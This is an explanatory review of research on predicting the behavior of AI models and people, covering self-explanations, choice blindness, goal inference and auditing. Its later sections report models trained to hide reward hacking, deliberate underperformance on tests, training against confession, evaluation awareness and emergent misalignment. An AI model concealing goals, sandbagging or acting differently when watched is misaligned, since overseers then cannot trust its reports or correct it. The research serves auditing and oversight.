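Some prediction errors also occur because models answer the same question differently on different occasions, which no explanation can fix. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting the model's most common answer would have removed at most 78% of the errors, while the explanations removed 36%. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers should therefore not treat a single run as definitive evidence about whether a model's explanation is faithful.

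### Which kind of explanation helps

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared several kinds of explanation using a single model judge, GPT-5 mini, and no human predictors. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and the judge predicted their exact answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows the range of gains across the three models.

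| Explanation given to GPT-5 mini | Gain in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before it answered | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's own justification, written after it answered | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten by another model as a smooth sentence | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential words | −1.1 to 0.6 |

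The justifications that a user gets by asking "why?" afterwards were among the least useful, and smooth writing didn't help. Step-by-step reasoning looks much more useful, but much of its value came from the information it contained about the passage. When GPT-5 mini used one model's reasoning to predict a different model's answers, it kept about three-quarters of the gain (18.2 points instead of 24.0). In one example, the model noted in its reasoning that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine. The follow-up question was when that office was founded, so the judge correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. The same information would have helped the judge predict any careful reader's response.

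In the January experiment, however, justifications written afterwards helped the model judges slightly more than step-by-step reasoning did. The advantage of reasoning may therefore depend on having a passage to reason about.

### Explaining odd behavior

Supervisors need help predicting a model mainly when it does something strange, since they can usually predict its routine answers themselves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied such cases in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). They had an AI system search thousands of responses for unexpected behavior and find its cause by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the code's "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. The error apparently came from the original names, which suggest a range between a minimum and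 a maximum.

Karvonen and colleagues then asked two other models, both from the Qwen family, to explain their own odd behavior. Five model judges, ranging from the fairly weak Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, predicted whether particular edits would change that behavior. The judges predicted no better with the explanations than they did by reading the original conversation.

The researchers also trained the two models on tens of thousands of investigated cases to explain their behavior as the investigations had. The trained explanations helped weaker judges but made stronger ones less accurate. The models confidently gave specific causes that were often wrong. Strong judges could already predict fairly well from the conversation alone, so believing a wrong explanation reduced their accuracy more.

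Tools that read a model's internal activity didn't help either. When predicting Gemma's behavior, Opus 4.8 scored 0.81 from the conversation alone and 0.81 with each of three such tools, where random guessing scores 0.5.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differed. A model that diagnoses heart disease from a short list of facts can often name the ones that mattered, but a model that misreads code because of a variable's name probably won't mention the name. If so, explanations help least with errors like the second, where a supervisor most needs them. But Karvonen and colleagues deliberately searched for surprising behavior, so their results may not generalize to everyday use, and neither study shows how well people would have predicted the models' behavior.

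One of the August examples is especially similar to a famous finding about people. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, reasoning that the show had been a big hit. The show was also first on the list. When the investigating system moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

### People who explain choices they never made

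In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one (Wu, 2026, *Aligning to Illusions*). They attributed their choice to differences they thought they saw between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. A shopkeeper who believed these explanations would have ordered different stockings, although she could have changed which pair people chose by rearranging the ones she had.

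Later experiments on choice blindness got people to explain choices they hadn't made. Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They secretly swapped the photographs and asked people why they had chosen the face now in front of them. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and otherwise gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. *Magic on the Menu* describes a supermarket version in which researchers turned a double-ended jam jar upside down, so that shoppers tasted the jam they hadn't chosen and explained why they preferred it.

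Wu found much the same when 50 online workers chose the better of two AI-written answers. Wu then swapped the chosen answer for the rejected one 200 times, and the workers missed 91% of the swaps. One worker preferred an answer that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the same worker praised the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate.

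Some people may notice a swap and say nothing. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the face experiment with 32 people in Singapore, who reported 16.9% of the swaps immediately. But by the end, after they were asked a general question about problems with the task, three-quarters of them had reported at least one.

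According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, the reasons people gave for swapped choices did not differ significantly from the reasons they gave for real ones. Johansson and colleagues concluded that people may be making up their reasons for real choices too. That seems too strong, because someone who likes warm smiles may find one on either face and could truthfully give the same reason both times. The choices were also trivial. People did better when researchers reversed their answers to moral and political questions, but they still noticed only a third to a half of the changes, on subjects where most people would claim to know what they think.

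### Living up to a reason

Some philosophers think these experiments show that human decisions are as opaque as an AI system's. They argue that if we accept simplified and possibly inaccurate reasons from a doctor, we should accept them from a machine. Peters (2022) replies in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that giving a reason changes what a person does next.

A person's explanation of a past decision can be false and still help predict the next one, because people describe their own minds partly to commit themselves to behaving in a certain way. Philosophers call this mindshaping. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant because she dislikes his badly laid-out résumé, but says he lacked relevant experience. She knows that colleagues will object if she hires somebody equally inexperienced next week, so she starts checking applicants' experience, and her stated reason becomes a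 fair guide to her next decision.

The AI systems that Peters had in mind could not bring their decisions into line with their explanations. Typically, one program made the decision and a second worked out a plausible explanation by studying the first one's outputs. Suppose the first program used a prisoner's ethnicity to rate him likely to reoffend, but the second attributed the rating to his age. Nothing would make the first program start using age, so the explanation would stay wrong until a person noticed.

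Peters claims only that people's explanations sometimes predict their later decisions better than a machine's explanations predict its own, and he accepts that people sometimes fail to act on their reasons. He knew of no study that had compared the two. He relies partly on choice-blindness experiments, in which people explained why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected, and then kept choosing that face later. In another experiment, people who had unknowingly defended the opposite of their own political opinion still leaned toward that view a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

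The Singapore experiment is a useful test because it followed people for longer. Taya and colleagues asked participants to rate every face on the day of the experiment and again about two weeks later. For the 25 people who completed both ratings, the table shows how much higher they rated the face they had originally chosen than the one they had rejected, in standard deviations of each person's ratings.

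| | Same day | About two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose without explaining | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

On the same day, people's preferences had shifted toward whichever face they had explained, as Peters would expect. But on average they still preferred their original choice, so a judge who relied on their stated reasons would probably have been wrong more often than right. Two weeks later, the effect of explaining had disappeared. This is a harsh test of Peters's argument, because nobody would criticize a participant for changing her mind about a stranger's face. But it suggests that reasons have little lasting effect when nobody holds people to them.

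The short-term effect may not require giving reasons. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people chose blindly between two faces they had liked equally, so their preferences could not have guided the choice, but they still rated the chosen face higher afterwards. People who explain a swapped face may likewise come to prefer it just because they believe they chose it.

Peters also argues that people must usually act consistently with the reasons they give, because others rarely accuse them of inconsistency. But such accusations could be rare even if inconsistency were common, because an accuser would need to know about both the decision a person explained and the one that conflicts with it. A rejected applicant never sees the files of the people who were hired, and the recruiter's colleagues may not remember what she said about him.

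Supreme Court justices are a better test of his argument. They publish their reasons, and lawyers watch closely for contradictions. If giving reasons makes people predictable, experts who have read those reasons should predict votes much better than a statistical model that ignores legal reasoning. The legal experts in the 2002 study did only about one percentage point better than such a model on individual votes. The cases that reach the Court are unusually hard, so published reasons might be more useful for predicting ordinary judges.

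### Whether a model can be held to its reasons

Unlike the systems Peters described, a language model both decides and explains. Its input also includes its earlier answers in a conversation, so its explanation can influence its next answer. As a check on their method, Limpijankit and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo its earlier explanation along with each new input. Its outputs then contained everything the explanation implied, whereas its medical suggestions contained only about half when it worked without the explanation. A company could therefore make a model more predictable by including the model's stated reasons in the instructions for the next case.

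*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a language model also tended to stick with an earlier answer if it could see that the answer was its own. When the researchers attributed the answer to another model, seeing it made no significant difference to whether the model kept it.

Some language models can easily be led to accept a choice they didn't make. Wu had 15 models choose between two answers, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always objected, and the other six accepted the false claim between 4% and 33% of the time. One of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted it only 1.5% of the time when it had written down its reasons, but 51.7% of the time when it had stated only its choice. Writing down its reasons seems to have made that model stick to its choice, though removing the reasons clearly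 increased acceptance in only four of the 15 models.

When Wu instead told the models correctly what they had chosen but pressed them to choose differently, the typical model did so 91% of the time. Peters argues that other people's criticism keeps a recruiter to her stated reasons, but a little criticism usually made these models abandon a choice they had just justified.

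## Inferring goals from observed behavior

When people and models give unreliable reasons for what they do, an observer can watch their behavior instead. A taxi driver who says he is avoiding traffic may be running up the fare, but his passenger can see which way he turns and consider what goal would make that route sensible.

### Working backward from a route

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe this as planning in reverse. A planner starts with a goal and looks for the cheapest way to reach it. An observer starts with the actions and looks for the goal they would serve best, using a standard rule of probability called Bayes' rule:

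P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". For every goal she can think of, the observer takes how likely the goal was in the first place and multiplies it by how likely the target would be to act this way if it had that goal. She then compares the results.

Suppose one taxi driver in ten wants to run up the fare and the rest want to arrive quickly. Drivers who want a bigger fare take the long route 80% of the time. The others take it 20% of the time, when the short route is jammed. The probability that a driver wants a bigger fare and takes the long route is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability that he wants to arrive quickly and takes the long route is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. So if a driver takes the long route, the chance that he wants to run up the fare is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%.

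If the passenger has just heard that the short route is clear, an honest driver would take the long one perhaps 2% of the time. The probability that the driver is honest and takes the long route drops to 0.018. The chance that he is running up the fare rises to 82% because she knows more about the road, even though he has done nothing different.

She also needs an assumption about how sensibly the driver acts. Baker and colleagues assumed that targets usually choose the best action but sometimes make mistakes, and that costlier mistakes are rarer:

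P(action | goal) ∝ e^(β × value of the action)

With a β of 2, an action that takes one step more than the best one is about a seventh as likely. With a β of 0, the target acts at random, so an observer can't infer its goal from its behavior.

To test whether people reason this way, the researchers showed 16 participants short clips of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. They told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens. Each clip stopped before the dot reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a gap in a wall offered a shortcut to one of the goals. When the dot ignored the gap and went around the wall, participants rated that goal less likely.

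The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings, as long as the formula allowed the dot to change its goal occasionally. But a much cruder rule, that the dot's goal is whatever it last moved toward, reached 0.96. The two differed mainly when the latest moves were ambiguous and people had to remember whether the dot had used the gap.

Another 16 people saw a whole path and judged which goal the alien had been pursuing at an earlier point. They had read that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. The value of β that best fitted their ratings was 0.5, compared with 2 in the first experiment, which means they treated each move as weaker evidence.

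Baker and colleagues compared people's ratings with the formula rather than with the truth, so their results show that people infer goals fairly logically, but not how often they are right. The results also don't suggest that people reason this way only about humans. Liu and Spelke (2016) report that by the age of five, children explain what others do by assuming that they planned their actions to get the most benefit. Baker and colleagues also cite experiments in which infants expected even moving shapes to take efficient paths.

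### Human players and scripted agents

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how well people predict the moves of humans and simple programs in the same game. A player moves around a small grid and can pick up colored blocks. The researchers wrote ten scripts, such as patrolling the edge of the grid or carrying a green block to a corner. The programs followed the scripts exactly, while ten human players acted them out as they understood them, without seeing the code. Other participants watched 20 moves and predicted the next five. Twenty-five people predicted the human players' moves, and a separate study tested predictions of the programs' moves.

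Jha and colleagues also built an algorithm to make the same predictions. It uses a language model to write many short programs that could have produced the moves so far, gives more weight to those that fit best, and runs them to predict the next moves. It predicted about 52% of the scripted agents' next ten moves but only about 30% of the human players'. Random guessing among the six possible actions would be right about 17% of the time.

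People's overall accuracy did not differ significantly from the algorithm's for the scripted agents, and Jha and colleagues report that the two were about level for human players. So people, like the algorithm, probably found the scripted agents easier to predict than the human players, although samples this small could hide a considerable difference between people and the algorithm. That would be the opposite of the landing game result, where students predicted the human pilot better. The two results are compatible because the AI pilot flew in an unfamiliar way, while a program that walks around the edge of a grid follows an easily understood pattern without a human player's lapses in concentration.

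People did better than the algorithm when human players were pursuing a visible goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. They also did better on a clockwise patrol. The algorithm did better on some repetitive routines, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down. People had the advantage of seeing three other examples of the player's behavior before they started. Still, it makes sense that they did well when they could tell what the player was trying to achieve.

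People may do much worse at predicting a machine that follows a complicated rule with no obvious purpose. *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition* describes experiments in which people played rock, paper, scissors against simple algorithms. They readily exploited an opponent that always played rock after paper, but struggled to notice patterns that depended on longer sequences of moves.

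### Many goals fit the same behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can't reveal what someone wants. They divide a person into a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions. An observer who knows her complete behavior, π, has to find a pair that satisfies

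p(R) = π

Any goal can fit a person's observed behavior if it is paired with the right planner, meaning the way the person turns goals into actions. For example, a driver who always chooses the fastest route may want to save time and be good at it. He may instead want to waste time but be so incompetent that he does the opposite at every turn, or he may want nothing and drive purely by habit. All three descriptions predict every turn correctly.

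When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. By this measure, the incompetent time-waster is about as simple as the competent time-saver, because a programmer can turn one into the other by adding two minus signs. The driver with no goals is among the simplest, since his program only has to list what he does.

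A realistic description of a person would be longer, because it would have to include her biases and how strong each one is, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate, and how much for wine. So a preference for simplicity would favor a silly description over a realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this conclusion but don't prove it, because nobody has a formal definition of "realistic".

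The theorem is less of a problem for prediction than it sounds, because it assumes that the observer already knows what the target will do in every situation. In principle, then, someone could predict all of a target's choices without knowing its goal. The passenger would never be surprised by her driver, and would go wrong only if she tried to help him get what he wanted.

### The same record, opposite choices

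Real observers have seen a person or an AI act in some situations and want to predict their behavior in others. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) of Google DeepMind studied how accurately observers can make such predictions about AI. They made the problem easier by assuming that the observer knows the AI's goal, that the AI pursues it as well as it can, and that the AI has learned the true effects of its decisions in its training setting.

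They call an AI *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one of its options, and *strongly predictable* if she can rule out all but one.

The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original group of patients, 40% naturally have good blood pressure. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives them all good blood pressure. The table shows the success rates that follow from the paper's equations.

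| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original patients with good blood pressure | 50% | 100% |
| Original patients with poor blood pressure | 33% | 33% |
| All patients on the second drug, if the AI holds one set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
| All patients on the second drug, if it holds another | 80% | 40% |

Both sets of beliefs fit the original patients perfectly. They differ only on how people with naturally poor blood pressure would respond to each treatment once the drug had improved their blood pressure, which the AI has never observed. The AI would choose B with the first set and A with the second. Even an observer who had watched every decision it ever made couldn't rule out either treatment, so the AI isn't even weakly predictable.

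The record narrows the possibilities a little. Bellot and colleagues calculate that the AI might expect B to beat A by as much as 80 points, or A to beat B by as much as 40. The range would shrink if the new situation had been common in the original data. Suppose 95% of the original patients had naturally had good blood pressure, with the same success rates. Even if A succeeded and B failed for all of the remaining 5%, A would succeed 52.5% of the time and B 95% of the time. The observer could then be certain that the AI would choose B.

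Watching the AI in several settings can also narrow the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that something about its patients has changed without learning what, the observer can't rule out any decision it might make, however long she has watched it.

### What observers share with other humans

Both results apply to people as well as machines. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring human goals, and Bellot and colleagues' mathematics would apply to a doctor who had treated the same patients and tried to do her best for them. Someone who had only watched her work couldn't predict what she would prescribe alongside the new drug.

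Yet people constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn by observing behavior. The taxi passenger assumes that the driver likes money, gets tired and would rather not drive in circles. She never considers that he might want to waste time but be bad at it. In terms of Bayes' rule, she starts with sensible probabilities for his goals and a good idea of how a person with each goal would act.

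Some of these assumptions come from culture. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behavior. People from the same culture can also differ. In a 1974 study, participants disagreed about which choice in a puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

Shared assumptions make observers agree, but observers who agree can still be wrong. They are probably roughly right about other humans, because observers and targets have similar bodies and needs. This is a good reason to expect human goals to be easier to identify than an AI's, but none of these studies measured whether they are. Shared biology also only suggests familiar motives, such as money, pride and politics, without showing which one is driving a particular person. Colleagues of the spies Ames,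 Hanssen and Montes were familiar with such motives and still misjudged the three.

Observers can also consider what an AI's developers chose to reward in training. They don't have comparable information about a colleague's upbringing. But the AI may have adopted a different goal that happened to earn the same rewards. Bellot and colleagues imagine that their medical AI cares about its own notion of health instead of the measure its developers use. If a good result on the developers' measure is also good by the AI's own notion at least 90% of the time, the AI could prefer A to B by as much as 64 points, up from 40.

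### Surprises from training

Even the researchers who train a model have been badly surprised by its behavior. Betley and colleagues trained a language model on code with security flaws and found that it gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to coding, an effect now known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that they discovered the effect by accident, and describes most later findings as lucky discoveries too, rather than predictions from a general theory.

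We can't tell from an accidental discovery how many specialists would have predicted the effect if asked. Later experiments give a better idea of how hard such predictions are.

*Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research, reports that harmless training data can also lead a model to give misaligned answers. The researchers trained one model on aesthetic preferences and another on scatological ones, then asked each model eight open-ended questions, 150 times each. Among the coherent answers, 54 of 918 from the first model (5.9%) and 47 of 1,039 from the second (4.5%) counted as misaligned. In an earlier study, the rate was 4.0% for a model trained on deliberately misaligned code.

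Specialists can also misread the effect after they have found it. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. The researchers later traced most of the quick recovery to the length of the answers in the training data. When they evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, they could make the models misaligned, cure them and make them misaligned again.

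*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a model's measured rate of misalignment depends on who or what judges its answers, the cutoff used and the questions asked. Two models with similar rates can also misbehave in very different ways, so a forecaster could predict a model's rate correctly and still be wrong about what it will do.

A manager who asks a programmer to cut corners on security doesn't expect him to start giving strangers harmful advice, and with a human she would almost certainly be right. These experiments are fairly good evidence that knowing people is a poor guide to how training will change a model. They are weaker evidence that it is a poor guide to a model's next answer, because roughly 19 out of 20 coherent answers in the experiments with harmless data were not classed as misaligned.

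### Searching a model for a hidden goal

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal or habit and challenge others to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in how it was graded, and to conceal this. Three of four human teams found the hidden goal. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 100%.

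Access to a model's internals can matter a great deal. In a game run by Taylor and colleagues, auditors had to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests of ability, and observing the models' answers alone was not enough.

Human teams are hard to recruit, and they can't repeat a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. For example, one model subtly favored Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator questioned a model at length, then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

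| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus summaries from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that adjusts the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that has the model continue many different texts | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that has the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |

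Extra information sometimes made the investigator perform worse. The honesty tool often led models to report faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions. In other cases, the investigator had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one model became increasingly peppy as a conversation went on, and the investigator mistook this for flattery even though the other auditor's summaries described it directly.

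The investigator's success also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. It succeeded 51.3% of the time, averaged across tools, with models trained on documents describing the behavior and given the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind of model most resembles a future model with a hidden goal of its own. They also suspect that implanted habits may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually in training.

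All 56 models contained something hidden, so the study doesn't show how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model. An employer looking for a disloyal employee faces a much harder problem, because nearly all her employees are loyal.

### Rerunning the target

Auditors can start over with a model in a way that nobody can with a person. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations of each model with each of 13 sets of tools, more than 11,000 in total, and each investigation could start with a fresh copy that remembered nothing of the earlier ones. A detective's questions put a suspect on guard, and the detective can't erase the conversation and try a different approach.

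Auditors can find a model's rare behavior by running the same situation many times. If a model does something harmful in 1% of runs, 300 runs have about a 95% chance of showing it at least once. A manager could not put an employee through the same temptation 300 times. An auditor can also change one detail and run the situation again to see what caused the behavior, without relying on the model's explanation. Karvonen and colleagues did this when they renamed two variables, and the model stopped misreading the code.

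Looking inside a model has helped investigators less than one would hope. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that read or changed internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, these tools lowered it by three or four points. They can still help in particular cases. When one model was skeptical of AI regulation, the investigator discovered this in only 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, but in 8 of 16 with a tool that picks out recognizable concepts in the model's internal activity. It succeeded in 15 of 16 when a helper instead supplied the opening words of many of the model's answers.

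### When the target recognizes the test

All these methods assume that the model behaves the same in tests as in real use. This may not hold if the model has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognizes that it may be in a test. Sheshadri and colleagues mention that other researchers have already built models with evaluation awareness to study it.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful habit that would appear in 1% of runs. She runs 300 tests and sees nothing wrong. If the model can't tell tests from real use, the chance that it has the habit falls to about 0.5%. If a model with the habit would always recognize a test and behave well, the chance stays at 10% despite the 300 clean results.

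If she thinks a harmful model is equally likely to recognize the tests or not, the chance falls to about 5.5%. A million more tests would lower it only to about 5.3%, because almost all the remaining risk comes from models that would pass every test. She would then learn more from one test the model couldn't distinguish from ordinary work.

Observers couldn't predict from its record what Bellot and colleagues' medical AI would do in a new situation, even though the AI wasn't deceptive. A model that can distinguish a test from real use may likewise behave differently in each without being deceptive.

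People also behave differently when they know that someone is watching. For example, an employee may be careful during an inspection but not the next day. But a manager sees her staff on hundreds of ordinary days when they have no reason to suspect a test. An auditor can similarly study records of a model's everyday use, though she then has to wait for rare situations to arise instead of creating them.
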